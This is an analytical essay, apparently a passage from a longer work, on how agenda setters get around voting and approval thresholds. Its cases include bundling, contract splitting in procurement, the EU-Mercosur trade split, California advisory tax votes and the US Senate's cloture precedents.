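A proposer with a long list of indivisible policies can still change the outcome a great deal by choosing how to bundle them. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* gives an example with 13 voters and 21 issues, all equally important to each voter. A bundle of the 11 popular proposals gets only two votes, while a bundle of the ten unpopular ones gets ten. An essay in The New York Times (2025) describes an extreme case in which a committee supports proposals in 10 of 11 policy areas but rejects everything once an agenda setter groups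 them into three bills.

To design bills like these, a proposer has to know what the voters want. *Informational loss in bundled bargaining* (Chen and Eraslan, 2013) studies legislators who know their own ideological positions but not each other's. They talk before the proposer makes an offer, and they may reveal less if she will combine ideology and money in one bill. She can lose more from having less information than she gains from bundling. In a small council whose members vote together every month, the proposer may already know enough that this matters little.

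No published experiment appears to have tested what happens when a proposer can slice policies and recombine the pieces. Câmara and Eguia noted in 2017 that researchers knew less about slicing than about bundling. The closest laboratory design is by Fischbacher and Schudy (2010). A three-member committee votes on a reform made up of three bills, each of which benefits the group overall but has only minority support. The reform needs unanimous approval. If it fails, the members vote on each bill separately by simple majority. The experiment compares a package with its parts, but it doesn't test what a proposer would do if she could cut up the bills herself.

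The model assumes that voters can't make binding deals. In another experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy, committee members voted on a series of proposals, and in some groups a chair chose the order. Members traded votes even without binding deals, which suggests that the model underestimates informal cooperation. But they traded votes to pass early proposals, and did little to punish chairs who arranged the order to benefit themselves. Chairs returned favours more often than other members did, which helped to protect them.

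In the US House of Representatives, leaders sometimes pass measures separately and then join them without a vote on the combination. Meinke (2016) studies the "bifurcated rules" that allow this. His preliminary evidence suggests that they help the majority party's leaders secure policies that benefit the party, while letting members take whatever position suits them on each part. A combination like parts A and B could pass this way. The House does vote on the special rule itself, though, so a majority has at least accepted the procedure, and members who object to the combination can vote against the rule.

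## Keeping each part below a size limit

To recombine pieces of policy into winning bills, a proposer has to know a lot about what each voter wants. She needs much less to get around a size trigger, only enough votes to meet the easier rule and a project that she can divide.

If a rule sets the number of votes required only by the size of the part up for a vote, a proposer can lower the requirement by splitting a project. Suppose the number of votes required never falls as size grows, and the whole project needs more votes than a decision of some smaller size a. If the proposer splits the project into parts no larger than a, each part needs no more votes than a decision of size a, and so fewer than the whole project.

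In the council of nine, a project of size 360 with five supporters falls one vote short when it is decided as a whole. If it is split into four parts of 90, each is below the limit of 100 and passes 5–4. Three parts wouldn't be enough, because three amounts below 100 can't add up to 360.

Adding more steps to the rule doesn't reduce the incentive to split a project. Suppose the council requires six votes for projects of 100 or more, seven from 200 and eight from 300. The whole project now needs eight votes, but a part at 90 still needs only five, so the proposer has more to gain from splitting than before. She gains nothing from splitting only if the rule requires the same number of votes at every size, which removes the size trigger. A body that wants to keep the trigger has to consider more than the part being voted on, usually by adding the parts together.

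### What holds splitting back

Even where nothing forbids splitting, it isn't free. Each part needs its own paperwork, its own contract and its own vote. Suppose the five supporters think the project at 360 is worth 400 to the town, a gain of 40, and each extra contract costs the town 10. Three extra contracts cost 30, so the supporters still come out ahead. At 15 each, the extra contracts cost 45, and they would rather drop the project. In general, splitting a project worth v that costs S into n parts, at a cost of c for each extra part, is worthwhile if

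v − S > (n − 1)c.

A lower limit raises n. If the council's limit were 50, the project would need eight parts, and even at 10 each, the seven extra contracts would cost more than the project gains.

Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, build this repeated cost into a model of a public buyer. He may hold a simple auction for purchases up to a limit k, but above it he has to run a more elaborate one. To stay with the simple auction, he can either shrink the purchase to k or buy several parts of size k, paying the cost of an auction, τ, each time. With n bidders whose costs are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the purchase, the expected price is 2/(n + 1) of that value. Each auction therefore leaves him with k(n − 1)/(n + 1) − τ. Several auctions are better for him than one if this amount is positive, which means

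k > τ(n + 1)/(n − 1).

With three bidders, the buyer prefers to split the purchase when the limit is more than twice the cost of running an auction. Below that point, each auction costs him more than he gains from it, so he prefers to shrink the purchase and run only one. He runs that one only because he has to buy something in the model.

Ivars and Olave Cruz conclude that a law can discourage splitting by making the simple procedure more expensive to run. That would work in a council too, but it would burden every small decision that was never part of a larger one.

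Splitting a job may also make it cost more or reduce its value. A builder who would do the whole job for 360 may charge more for four separate visits, and four different builders may produce work that doesn't fit together. One of the five supporters may also change her mind halfway, though former opponents may then vote to finish the job, as with the half-built bridge.

Splitting can also be obvious, as when four contracts at 90 for adjoining stretches of the same road appear on one evening's agenda. The proposer can make it less obvious by spreading the contracts over several months or departments, though this causes delay. But if no rule forbids splitting, the four opponents can do little except complain.

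### How researchers measure avoidance

Buyers who split a contract to avoid a limit rarely put that in writing, so researchers look for signs of it in contract values. The usual sign is bunching, an excess of contracts just under the limit. If the limit is 100, for example, there may be many more contracts at 99 than at 101. Without the limit, there would be no reason to find such a gap, because the number of contracts should change gradually with their value.

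To measure bunching, a researcher sorts the contracts into narrow bins by value, perhaps 1% of the limit wide, and fits a smooth curve to the bins some distance from the limit. The curve, extended across the gap, gives an estimate of how many contracts each bin near the limit would otherwise have held. If nⱼ is the number of contracts in bin j and ĉⱼ is the number on the curve, the excess is

B = Σ(nⱼ − ĉⱼ),

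summed over the bins just below the limit. Many studies also report b, which is B divided by the average height of the curve in those bins. If the curve predicts 20 contracts in each of the last five bins and there are 300 in total, B is 200 and b is 10. Since b depends on the width of the bins, its values aren't comparable between studies that use different widths.

Round numbers are a problem for this method. Legislators and officials tend to choose them when setting limits and budgets, so contracts might cluster at a limit even if nobody were avoiding it. The more convincing studies therefore use limits that changed over time or that differ between buyers.

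### Public contracts

In July 2006, the Czech Republic introduced new size limits below which officials could choose at least five firms and invite only those to bid. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts then bunched just below the limits, especially in construction and services. An earlier draft, Palguta and Pertold (2015), *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, covers more than 45,000 projects between 2005 and 2010. It estimates that there were 581 excess projects just below the limits in construction, 501 in services and 282 in goods, together about 11% of all projects awarded under the new procedure. In 2005, before the reform, there was no statistically significant excess in any of the three groups. In later years, the construction spike stayed at the legal limit. If the state had simply needed many projects of about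 that size, the spike would have moved up with prices.

Palguta and Pertold found that the manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to firms with untraceable owners. Czech law at the time allowed companies to issue shares that belonged to whoever held the paper, so an official could own part of a bidder without anyone knowing. A wish to save time could explain why officials avoid open competition, but it does not easily explain why these firms won more often.

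Hungary made a similar change in 2011, with a limit of 25 million forints, then about $90,000. Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that buyers set contract values to avoid auctions, and that the freedom to choose bidders raised prices and led to less productive contractors. His earlier draft, Szucs (2017), *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, reports that after the reform, but not before, there was a spike in contracts just below the limit, and that there were too few just above it. It estimates that the freedom to choose bidders raised prices by about 8% and led to contractors that were about 12% less productive. In a simulation, the best limit was about 6 million forints.

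A study of Colombia is better able to rule out round numbers as an explanation, because the legal limits there change every January with the minimum wage. Colombian law sets two limits for each public body, in multiples of the monthly minimum wage. Above the upper limit, which ranges from 280 to 1,000 times the wage depending on the body's budget, the default is an open tender. At a tenth of that amount or less, a buyer needs only a five-day invitation and awards the contract to the lowest bidder.

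Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, estimate that between 2015 and 2026 there were 49,631 more contracts just below the lower limit than a smooth curve would predict, equal to 86% of all contracts within 5% below that limit. At the upper limit the excess was 3,157, or 63%. When they tested the previous year's limits instead, they found no excess. Consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure on both sides of the upper limit, showed no bunching there. In Chile, which abolished one of its limits in 2024, tenders no longer bunched at that value in the next two years.

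In *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement*, Tas (2023) applied a statistical test to individual authorities and found a high probability of bunching in 10–13% of them. Those authorities used competitive procedures less often and were more likely to award contracts repeatedly to the same firm. A national average can therefore hide a small group of authorities that bunch heavily.

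The harm is harder to establish than the bunching. At Colombia's upper limit, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that contracts moved below the line attracted 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7.0 for those just above it. Their prices also fell less from the official estimate, by 4.6% instead of 8.7%. Buyers chose which contracts to move, so these differences don't prove that moving them caused the worse results. In Italy, manipulation also reduced the number of bidders, but public works had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. Bunching alone doesn't show whether an official avoided a slow procedure to serve the public or to favor a friend.

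### Split, shrunk or undervalued

A contract just below a limit need not be part of anything larger. Suppose a project costs 110 and the limit is 100. A buyer has several ways to avoid the harder procedure:

| Method | What the buyer does | What appears in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Signs two contracts at 55 | Two contracts well below the limit |
| Shrinking | Builds less, for 95 | One contract just below the limit |
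| Undervaluing | Estimates 95 and pays 110 | One contract just below the limit, with a higher final bill |
| Adding later | Signs a contract at 95 and extends it by 15 | One contract just below the limit, with a later change |

Looking for bunching just below the limit can miss the split this table starts with. Two contracts at 55 are far below 100, and even the council's four parts at 90 are missed if a researcher looks only at the last 5% below the limit. Splitting causes bunching only when the buyer makes the parts nearly as large as the rule allows. Splitting would be even harder to detect if the rule were gradual, with each additional 10 in cost requiring slightly more support. Buyers would then gain little by trimming a project from 110 to 99, so there would be no spike, but cutting the project in half would still reduce the support needed for each part.

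The Hungarian evidence fits the other methods better than splitting. In Szucs's 2017 model, buyers give up some of a contract's value to use the easier procedure, and they will give up 25 percentage points more when a politically connected firm is bidding. The Hungarian investigative outlet Atlatszo describes bids of 24.9 million and 24.99 million forints, and a security company that won contracts from the state development bank with a bid one forint below the limit. Somebody set that price to fit the rule, but that doesn't mean there was a second contract.

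One way to tell these methods apart is to compare the number of contracts missing above the limit with the number of extra contracts below it. If buyers only shrink or undervalue contracts, each one missing above the limit should reappear just below it. Splitting turns one large contract into several smaller ones, so it should add more contracts below the limit than are missing above it.

Ivars and Olave Cruz studied about 120,000 contracts signed by Colombia's national government between 2018 and early 2024. They compared public bodies that had similar budgets but fell in different budget bands and so faced different limits. At the lower limit, the excess of contracts below it was 60% of the comparison group's contracts, and the shortage above it was 57%. Because the two figures are so close, they conclude that buyers there mostly shrink contracts, which is legal in Colombia, rather than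 split them, which is illegal.

They also searched for split contracts directly. Their algorithm flagged contracts from the same buyer if they were of the same type, fell within seven days of each other, had almost the same duration and differed by no more than 30% in estimated value. The algorithm found some splitting near the lower limit, but shrinking contracts was the main method there. There was no jump in flagged contracts near the upper limit, and there were more of them among buyers who did not face that limit than among those who did.

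Ivars and Olave Cruz nevertheless suggest that splitting is the main method at the upper limit. The evidence for this is weak. Splitting should produce a larger excess below the limit than shortage above it, but the shortage was 48% and the excess only 27%. The parts may have been too far below the limit to be counted, or some buyers may have given up on the purchase instead of splitting it. They acknowledge that the algorithm would also miss a careful official who made the parts unequal or signed them months apart.

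Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño get a different result when they include local governments. Contracts missing between the lower limit and one and a half times that limit account for only 31% of the excess below it. At the upper limit, the figure is 80%. The unmatched contracts at the lower limit could be pieces of much larger purchases, or purchases that buyers would otherwise have made in some other way.

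To test for splitting, they looked for "siblings", meaning purchases by the same body, of the same family of products, published within 45 days of each other. Purchases just below the lower limit were no more likely to have a sibling than smaller ones. They were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2%, but this difference is too small for splitting to explain much of the excess just below the limit. The smaller purchases may themselves include split contracts, since the halves of a divided purchase often end up far below the limit, so there could still be a good deal of splitting among them.

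Additions made after a contract is awarded may matter more. Colombian law lets a buyer increase a contract by up to half its initial value. Among the contracts that buyers had apparently moved below the upper limit, 46% ended up above it. Additions are common in Colombia, but these contracts were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive one than ordinary contracts of the same value. An addition works much like the second part of a split project, except that the limit doesn't apply to it. If the council of nine had such a rule, five members could approve a contract at 95 and then let it grow to 142.

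### Avoiding a shareholder vote

In public purchasing, splitting a contract usually lets officials avoid a more open competition rather than a vote. Company takeovers are closer to the council's problem. The main US stock exchanges require a company to get its shareholders' approval if it pays for a takeover by issuing new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones. Managers can stay below this limit by paying more of the price in cash.

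*Vote Avoidance and Shareholder Voting in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Li, Liu and Wu, 2018) found that acquirers avoid shareholder votes by paying for takeovers with more cash and fewer shares. They raise the cash by cutting payouts to shareholders and issuing more shares. Issuing shares to raise the cash is close to splitting. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and a takeover would cost 25 million new ones. Paying entirely in shares requires a vote. But the company could first sell 6 million new shares to investors, then pay for the takeover with that cash and 19 million more shares, without a vote on the takeover. Its old shareholders own 80% of the company either way.

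Companies were more likely to avoid a vote on the deals where shareholders would most want a say. They were more likely to do so when the deal was risky, when managers' interests were further from shareholders', and when large investment institutions owned less of the company. Companies that avoided a vote also made higher offers, and their own share prices did worse when they announced the deal.

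It is less certain that a vote would have improved the deals. Li and colleagues compare takeovers just above and just below the 20% limit, and find that voting raises the acquirer's returns at the announcement, mainly for certain kinds of company. This comparison works best if chance decides which side of the limit a deal falls on, but they also find that managers often choose the side. Szucs raises the same objection to comparing Hungarian contracts on either side of the 25 million forint limit. When he corrected for this using contracts from before the reform, the estimated effect on contractors' productivity fell from 32% to 12%.

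## Separating out the part that needs fewer approvals

To get around a subject trigger, a proposer has to separate out a part of the plan that the trigger doesn't cover. Suppose the council of nine can repair a road with five votes but can sell public land only if all nine members agree. A plan to sell a field and repair the road beside it needs nine votes. If the council votes on the repair separately, five members can pass it, and the other four lose their veto over the road. They may have had that veto only because somebody combined the repair with the sale. But if they agreed to plan the road only on the understanding that the two would stay together, the five have changed the terms after getting their cooperation.

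The European Union is having this argument over its agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. The Mercosur members taking part are Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay.

### One negotiation, two texts

The EU has exclusive power over trade agreements and can make them without its member states as parties. It shares power with the states over subjects such as the environment and consumer protection. *The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement* (Dimitrakos, 2026) explains that an agreement covering both kinds of subject is "mixed", so the member states become parties alongside the EU. Each state then has to ratify it.

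On 3 September 2025, the European Commission presented the Mercosur agreement as two texts:

| | Partnership agreement | Interim trade agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Political dialogue, cooperation and trade | Trade and investment |
| Council of the EU | Unanimity, according to the European Parliament | Qualified majority |
| European Parliament | Consent | Consent |
| National ratification | All 27 member states | None |
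| How long it lasts | No fixed end | Until the partnership agreement enters into force |

The Commission in effect copied the trade rules into a second, interim agreement with an easier procedure, so both texts contain essentially the same trade obligations. A national parliament can still block the partnership agreement and its provisions on political cooperation, but doing so no longer stops the trade deal, because the interim agreement stays in place until the partnership agreement replaces it.

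The Commission wanted this result. Its lawyers meant to protect trade deals from national vetoes after years of trouble with ratification, according to *The Mercosur deal tests Europe's geoeconomic ambition* (Spisak, 2026). As of March 2026, for example, ten member states had still not ratified the EU's trade agreement with Canada, most of which has applied provisionally since 2017.

The states' veto in the Council may also be weaker than the table suggests. The Commission began by negotiating an association agreement, a form of close partnership with outside countries for which the EU treaties require unanimity. But the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/185* (2026), which authorised the signing of the partnership agreement, cites articles on trade, transport, development and economic cooperation as its legal basis, and not the article on association agreements.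 A qualified majority in the Council might therefore be enough for the partnership agreement too. If so, the change from "association" to "partnership" had some of the effect of a relabelling, and the states can veto that text only when they ratify it.

### From the mandate to provisional application

In 1999 the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate an association agreement with Mercosur. In May 2018 it adopted conclusions on how the EU should handle trade agreements. The European Parliament's *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026) quotes two parts of them. The Council said that it would decide case by case whether to split trade agreements, but it also listed the agreement with Mercosur among those that "will remain mixed agreements".

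Negotiators reached a deal in principle on trade in 2019 and finished the talks in December 2024. When the Council approved the interim trade agreement on 9 January 2026, France, Poland, Ireland, Austria and Hungary voted against it and Belgium abstained, according to White & Case's *EU to provisionally apply EU–Mercosur Interim Trade Agreement pending CJEU opinion* (2026). That left 21 states in favour, well above the required 15. Spisak calls the majority narrow, so the vote must have been close on the population requirement. Under unanimity, any of the five opponents could have blocked the agreement.

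The two sides signed both texts on 17 January. Four days later, the European Parliament voted 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions, to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the texts were compatible with the treaties. The Real Instituto Elcano's *The European Parliament halts the EU-MERCOSUR agreement in court* cautions that this wasn't a vote on the agreement itself, since some members wanted legal certainty and did not oppose the deal. Parliament also objected to a clause on compensation for new EU regulations, and to possible limits on precautionary health and environmental rules. The Court could therefore reject the agreement for reasons unrelated to the split.

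Parliament's request suspended its own vote on consent but didn't stop the Council and the Commission from applying the trade agreement provisionally. The treaties don't strictly require Parliament's consent for that step, though Spisak notes that the Commission had treated getting it as prudent in other cases, including the agreement with Canada. After all four Mercosur countries had completed their procedures, the interim agreement began to apply on 1 May 2026, as a notice from the Council of the European Union confirms. A qualified majority in the Council had supported it, but Parliament had not yet voted on it.

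On 10 May, Poland asked the Court to annul the Council's decision and to suspend it in the meantime. Poland alleged a breach of the treaties, an abuse of powers and a failure of sincere cooperation, the duty of EU institutions and member states to deal with one another in good faith. It also warned that if the manoeuvre succeeded, the institutions might repeat it.

The Court's Vice-President refused to suspend the decision on 29 September. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application* (2026), Poland hadn't shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely before the final judgment. The decision being unlawful would not be enough to establish such damage. The Vice-President found no urgency, so he didn't need to consider how strong Poland's legal case was, and the order doesn't address whether the split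 was lawful.

Poland's main case and Parliament's request are both still pending. In November, MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026) reported that the Court's opinion could take until early 2028. But the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, expects a ruling in 2027 and no surprises, according to Cuarto Poder's *Esperan fallo sobre acuerdo con Mercosur* (2026).

Šefčovič also expects the trade agreement's early results to make ratification easier. As with the half-built bridge, the first stage can change the later vote, though for a different reason. The EU can end provisional application if the approvals fail, so provisional application is closer to a trial, and members of parliament may learn something useful from it. But exporters who have invested in the new trade will also have a reason to lobby for keeping it.

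### The veto that member states expected

The European Parliament's case against the split begins with the 1999 mandate, when the member states opened negotiations on an agreement that each of them could block. Parliament says nobody could have anticipated then that a separate trade agreement would take away that power. The Council repeated in 2018 that the agreement would be mixed. A government that disliked the farming provisions had less reason to fight every detail during the talks if it expected it could reject the final text.

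The split also took away a vote from national parliaments, some of which had already passed resolutions against ratifying the agreement. Parliament says this bypassed their right to ratify.

The Council reserved the right in 2018 to decide on splitting, which is a partial answer. It approved both texts in January 2026, so the Commission didn't impose the split on it. But the interim agreement needed only a qualified majority because the trade part was already separate. If departing from a mandate for an association agreement required unanimity, as concluding such an agreement does, then the Council decided by qualified majority whether a qualified majority was enough.

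The Commission's defenders reply that the states never had a veto over trade policy. All of them agreed to the treaties that gave this power to the EU, and a qualified majority is the normal rule for using it. A national parliament could block the trade provisions only because the negotiators had bundled them with subjects that needed every state's approval. On this view, the split removed a side effect of the bundling, and each state kept its veto over those other subjects.

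### What Opinion 2/15 settles

The Court dealt with a similar division of powers in Opinion 2/15, issued on 16 May 2017, on a trade agreement with Singapore. It found that the EU could conclude most of the agreement alone. The main exceptions were portfolio investment, which gives the investor no control over a company, and a system that let foreign investors bring claims against governments. Because of those parts, the agreement needed the member states' participation. The EU then split it in two, a precedent that B1 TV's *Cum au votat europarlamentarii români acordul UE-Mercosur* discusses in relation to Mercosur. The EU could conclude the new trade agreement alone, while the investment agreement went to the member states for ratification.

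This strongly supports the Commission's reply. A few provisions can bring a whole agreement under the harder procedure, and removing them can return the rest to the ordinary one. The states kept their veto over the provisions that had triggered the harder procedure.

The precedent helps only if the detached text contains nothing that needs the member states' approval. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (UE) 2026/183 del Consejo* (2026) includes articles on transport in the legal basis for signing the interim agreement, and the EU generally shares power over transport with its members. Those articles don't necessarily mean that the states must approve the agreement. In Opinion 2/15, on the Singapore agreement, the Court held that the EU alone could agree to the commitments on transport services because they could affect rules it had already adopted. But the Court would need to check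 that the Mercosur commitments are similar, and that the investment provisions avoid the areas it excluded in the Singapore case.

Opinion 2/15 is much less helpful on the 1999 mandate. The Court decided who had power over the contents of an ordinary trade agreement. It didn't consider whether the Commission could divide an agreement after the Council had told it to negotiate a mixed one.

The form of the agreement also matters, because the treaties require unanimity in the Council for an association agreement, even when it includes trade provisions that the EU could agree to by qualified majority in a separate text. The member states therefore had no veto over trade taken alone, but they did have one over the agreement that the Council originally asked for. The Commission's reply answers the complaint about the division of powers better than the one about the mandate.

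### A California tax with an advisory vote

Local governments in California have a different way to avoid a supermajority, which is to separate a tax from the legal restriction on how its revenue is spent. A general tax, whose revenue a city or county can spend on any public purpose, needs a simple majority of voters. A tax whose revenue is legally reserved for a specific purpose is a special tax, and it needs two-thirds if local officials put it on the ballot. *Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Assn. v. City of Roseville* quotes the state code's definitions of both. A county that wants a tax for roads can ask voters for a general tax and, on the same ballot, ask for their non-binding opinion on whether to spend it on roads.

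Santa Clara County's transport authority at first put a half-cent sales tax and the list of projects it would fund in a single measure, which went to voters in 1992. The California Supreme Court held in *Santa Clara County Local Transportation Authority v. Guardino* that this was a special tax, so the 54.1% of the vote it received was not enough.

In 1996 the county put the tax and the list of projects to voters as separate measures. Measure B proposed a half-cent sales tax for nine years "for general county purposes". Measure A, which was only advisory, called for spending any new sales tax on listed transport improvements, including road widening, rail and street repairs. Measure A won 77.6% of the vote and Measure B won 51.8%.

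Opponents sued, arguing that the two measures were inseparable and together amounted to a special tax. In *Coleman v. County of Santa Clara* (Wunderlich, 1998), a state appeal court upheld the tax because either measure could pass without the other and the county remained free to spend the revenue on anything. The different results on the two measures also suggested that voters understood the questions were separate.

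The opponents' arguments were also hard to reconcile. In the voter pamphlet, they warned that Measure B was a "huge blank check" and that the money might never reach transport. In court, they argued that the tax was so closely tied to transport that it should count as earmarked. The supporters' message was mixed too. They told voters that the county could use the money for general purposes, but also that passing Measure A would show that voters wanted it spent on the projects.

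The results don't show whether a binding version would have reached two-thirds. If the same people voted on both measures, between 29.4% and 51.8% of them supported both, and at least 25.8% voted for the spending list but against the tax. Some of those voters might have accepted a tax that the county had to spend on the list, while some supporters of Measure B might have preferred to let the county choose how to spend the money. The 54.1% vote in 1992 is a better guide, though it was four years old, and it suggests that a binding tax would have failed.

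The court had been much less tolerant when a county kept the earmark and changed the body that imposed the tax:

| Tax | Vote in favour | Limit on spending | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego justice facilities, 1988 | 50.8% | Binding | Needed two-thirds |
| Santa Clara transport, 1992 | 54.1% | Binding | Needed two-thirds |
| Santa Clara general tax, 1996 | 51.8% | Advisory only | Needed a simple majority |

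In *Rider v. County of San Diego*, the county had used a special agency that might have been exempt from the two-thirds requirement under an earlier California Supreme Court ruling, because the agency couldn't levy property taxes. The trial judge found a deliberate attempt to get around the requirement. The Supreme Court narrowed its earlier ruling, since otherwise any county could create such an agency to avoid the requirement and still keep a fully binding earmark.

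In the Santa Clara case, Wunderlich declined to look into the county's motives. He thought it irrational to require different majorities for two identical general taxes just because the officials behind one had particular projects in mind. He acknowledged that a county could now raise money by simple majority and spend it on a specific list of projects. But he concluded that the voters who created the two-thirds rule had meant to make only legally earmarked taxes harder to pass.

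Motive might matter more in Poland's case than it did in this one. EU courts can annul a measure as an abuse of powers if its main purpose was to evade a procedure that the treaties prescribe. But Poland would also have to show that the treaties prescribed the harder procedure for the trade text.

Whether the California ruling is persuasive depends on the purpose of the two-thirds rule. If the rule is meant to limit taxes, pairing a general tax with an advisory vote defeats it, because a general tax costs residents just as much as an earmarked one. But if the rule exists because an earmark restricts how later officials can spend the money, the county gave up the feature that required the larger majority. It may not have given up much in practice, since the trial court noted that supervisors could suffer politically if they ignored the advisory vote. The list therefore probably had some force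 even though it wasn't law.

Another appeals court took the same approach in 2018 when it upheld a Mendocino County cannabis tax that officials had paired with an advisory vote on spending, according to Best Best & Krieger's *General Tax Measure with Related Advisory Measure on Same Ballot*.

Since a California Supreme Court decision in 2017, courts have allowed special taxes to pass with a simple majority if citizens put them on the ballot by petition. Proposition 43 would have required two-thirds for those taxes from January 2027. Supporters wanted to close what they called a loophole. Opponents objected in the California Secretary of State's *Limits Voters' Ability to Raise Revenues for Local Government Services* (2026) that it would let just over a third of voters block what the rest wanted. Californians rejected the measure in November 2026, as Yu (2026) reports in *Voters reject initiative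 to make it harder to raise local taxes*. An early count in KCLU's *California gives props a thumbs up...or down* (2026) showed 45.1% in favour and 54.9% against.

The proposition would still have allowed the approach Santa Clara used, because it didn't change the threshold for general taxes. It might even have made that approach more attractive, since campaigners who could no longer pass an earmarked tax by simple majority would have had more reason to ask officials for a general tax with an advisory vote.

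### When separation respects the harder rule

Separation is easiest to justify when the detached part would have needed only the easier approval if someone had proposed it alone from the start. Repairing the road passes this test, as do a trade agreement confined to the EU's exclusive powers and a tax that the county can spend on anything. But a competent proposer will always choose a part that passes this test, so it can't be the only one.

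The part that still needs more approvals must also remain a real decision. The council still can't sell the field without nine votes, and if the repaired road is useful without the sale, members can refuse to sell without wasting the money. If the road leads only to houses that a developer will build on the field, approving it first puts pressure on them to sell. In the Mercosur case, each state can still veto the partnership agreement, and doing so would lose only its political and cooperation provisions. In Santa Clara, the separation was genuine only if supervisors could in practice have spent the money on something else. If everyone treated the advisory list as binding, the county had an earmarked tax without the two-thirds vote.

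A promise to keep the parts together makes separating them harder to justify, even if each part is then approved under the rule that applies to it. The four council members who helped plan the road did so on the understanding that they could block the whole plan. They have a fair claim to a say in changing those terms, under the rule that applied when they agreed to them. For Mercosur, that would have required a unanimous vote to replace the 1999 mandate before the Commission presented a separate trade agreement. France or Poland could then have refused, so a promise about procedure would have given each of them a veto that the treaties don't provide over a standalone trade agreement.

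## Changing which rule applies before the main vote

A proposer can also keep a plan whole and first get the voting body to lower the approval threshold or rule that it doesn't apply. This works whenever that first step takes fewer votes than the plan would have needed.

In the council of nine, the five supporters of the project costing 360 had to split it into four contracts. If a simple majority can change the council's rules, they can instead raise the limit from 100 to 400 and then approve the whole project as one contract, winning both votes 5–4.

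The disadvantage for the five is that the new limit also applies to later projects, including ones they oppose. Suppose a supporter gains 20 from this project. He expects other projects between 100 and 400 to come up later with exactly five votes each, and he is as likely as anyone else to be among the five. If he gains 20 when he is on the winning side and loses 40 when he isn't, each later project costs him on average

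(4/9) × 40 − (5/9) × 20 ≈ 6.7.

He therefore gains from raising the limit only if he expects fewer than three such projects. This restraint is weaker if the same five members expect to stay together, or if they exempt only their own project and leave the limit at 100 for everything else.

### Hungary's four-fifths clause

In 1995 Hungary's parliament added a clause to the constitution that required four-fifths of its members to agree on the rules for drafting a new one. The clause was meant to give opposition parties a say. But a two-thirds majority could amend the constitution, including this clause.

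In April 2010 Fidesz and its Christian Democrat allies won 263 of the 386 seats, five more than two-thirds but 46 short of four-fifths. They deleted the four-fifths clause later that year. In April 2011 they passed a new constitution by 262 votes to 44, while the Socialists and the green party LMP boycotted the vote, according to D&T's *New constitution passed* (2011).

Osvat and Osvat (2011) defend the new constitution partly by arguing that voters knew what to expect. Between the two rounds of the election, Fidesz's opponents had warned that it would replace the constitution if it won two-thirds of the seats, and voters gave it that majority anyway. This is a fair point about the mandate, although the coalition won only about 53% of the party-list vote. But the four-fifths clause existed to make even a government with a large mandate seek wider agreement, so the mandate doesn't resolve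 the complaint about the clause.

### How the US Senate reinterprets its rules

In the US Senate, bills and nominations need only a simple majority to pass, but a minority can prevent a final vote by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes a separate vote, called cloture. Since 1975 the Senate's Rule XXII has required three-fifths of all senators for this, normally 60. Ending debate on a change to the standing rules requires two-thirds of those voting, so on paper changing the cloture threshold is harder than meeting it.

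Senate majorities have avoided that obstacle by reinterpreting the rule without changing its text. When a senator claims that the rules require something, the presiding officer rules on the claim, and the Senate can overturn that ruling by a simple majority. *Majority Cloture for Nominations*, from the non-partisan Congressional Research Service, describes how Democrats used this power on 21 November 2013.

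Three weeks earlier, a vote to end debate on Patricia Millett's nomination as a judge had failed with 55 in favour and 38 against. The majority leader, Harry Reid, persuaded the Senate to reconsider that vote. He then claimed that ending debate needed only a simple majority for any nomination except to the Supreme Court. The presiding officer rejected the claim, as Rule XXII required, and senators overturned him 52–48. They then voted again on ending debate on Millett's nomination, and this time 55 votes were enough.

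Reid needed only a simple majority at every step because he made his claim just before the second cloture vote. Senators can usually debate an appeal against a ruling for as long as they like, so at another time he would have needed 60 votes to end debate on the appeal. But they can't debate a cloture motion, or an appeal connected with one. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley complained afterwards, in the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Option* (2013), that senators had no chance to debate the change before they voted on it.

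Republicans used the same method in 2017, as the Congressional Research Service (2017) recounts, and twice more in 2025:

| Date | What a simple majority could now do | Vote to overturn the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | End debate on any nomination except to the Supreme Court | 52–48 |
| April 2017 | End debate on a Supreme Court nomination | 52–48 |
| 11 September 2025 | End debate on a resolution to take up certain nominations as a group | 53–45 |
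| 17 September 2025 | End debate on the group of nominations | 52–47 |

In each case the majority leader wanted the presiding officer to rule against him, because overturning the ruling created the new precedent.

The 2025 changes also let the Senate bundle nominations even if a senator objected, which it could not do before. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) explains that Republicans began with a resolution listing 48 nominees. A simple majority could take up the resolution if it was executive business, but Republicans would have needed 60 votes if it was legislative business, as Democrats argued. The presiding officer found no precedent and left the question to the Senate, which sided with the Republicans 53–46. After the two rulings in the table, the Senate confirmed all 48 nominees in a single vote on 18 September. The change from unanimity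 to a simple majority took ten days and did not apply to judges or 21 of the most senior executive posts.

The Senate Republican Leader's office (2025) justified the change as a response to "blanket obstruction" by Democrats. By 7 October 2025 the Senate had confirmed 298 civilian nominees, 36% of them in the latest batch. Senators were still using the new procedure on 3 December 2026, when they voted 51–36 to end debate on another group resolution, which would have required more than 51 votes under the old rule (Yeas & Nays, *Senate roll call 293*, 2026).

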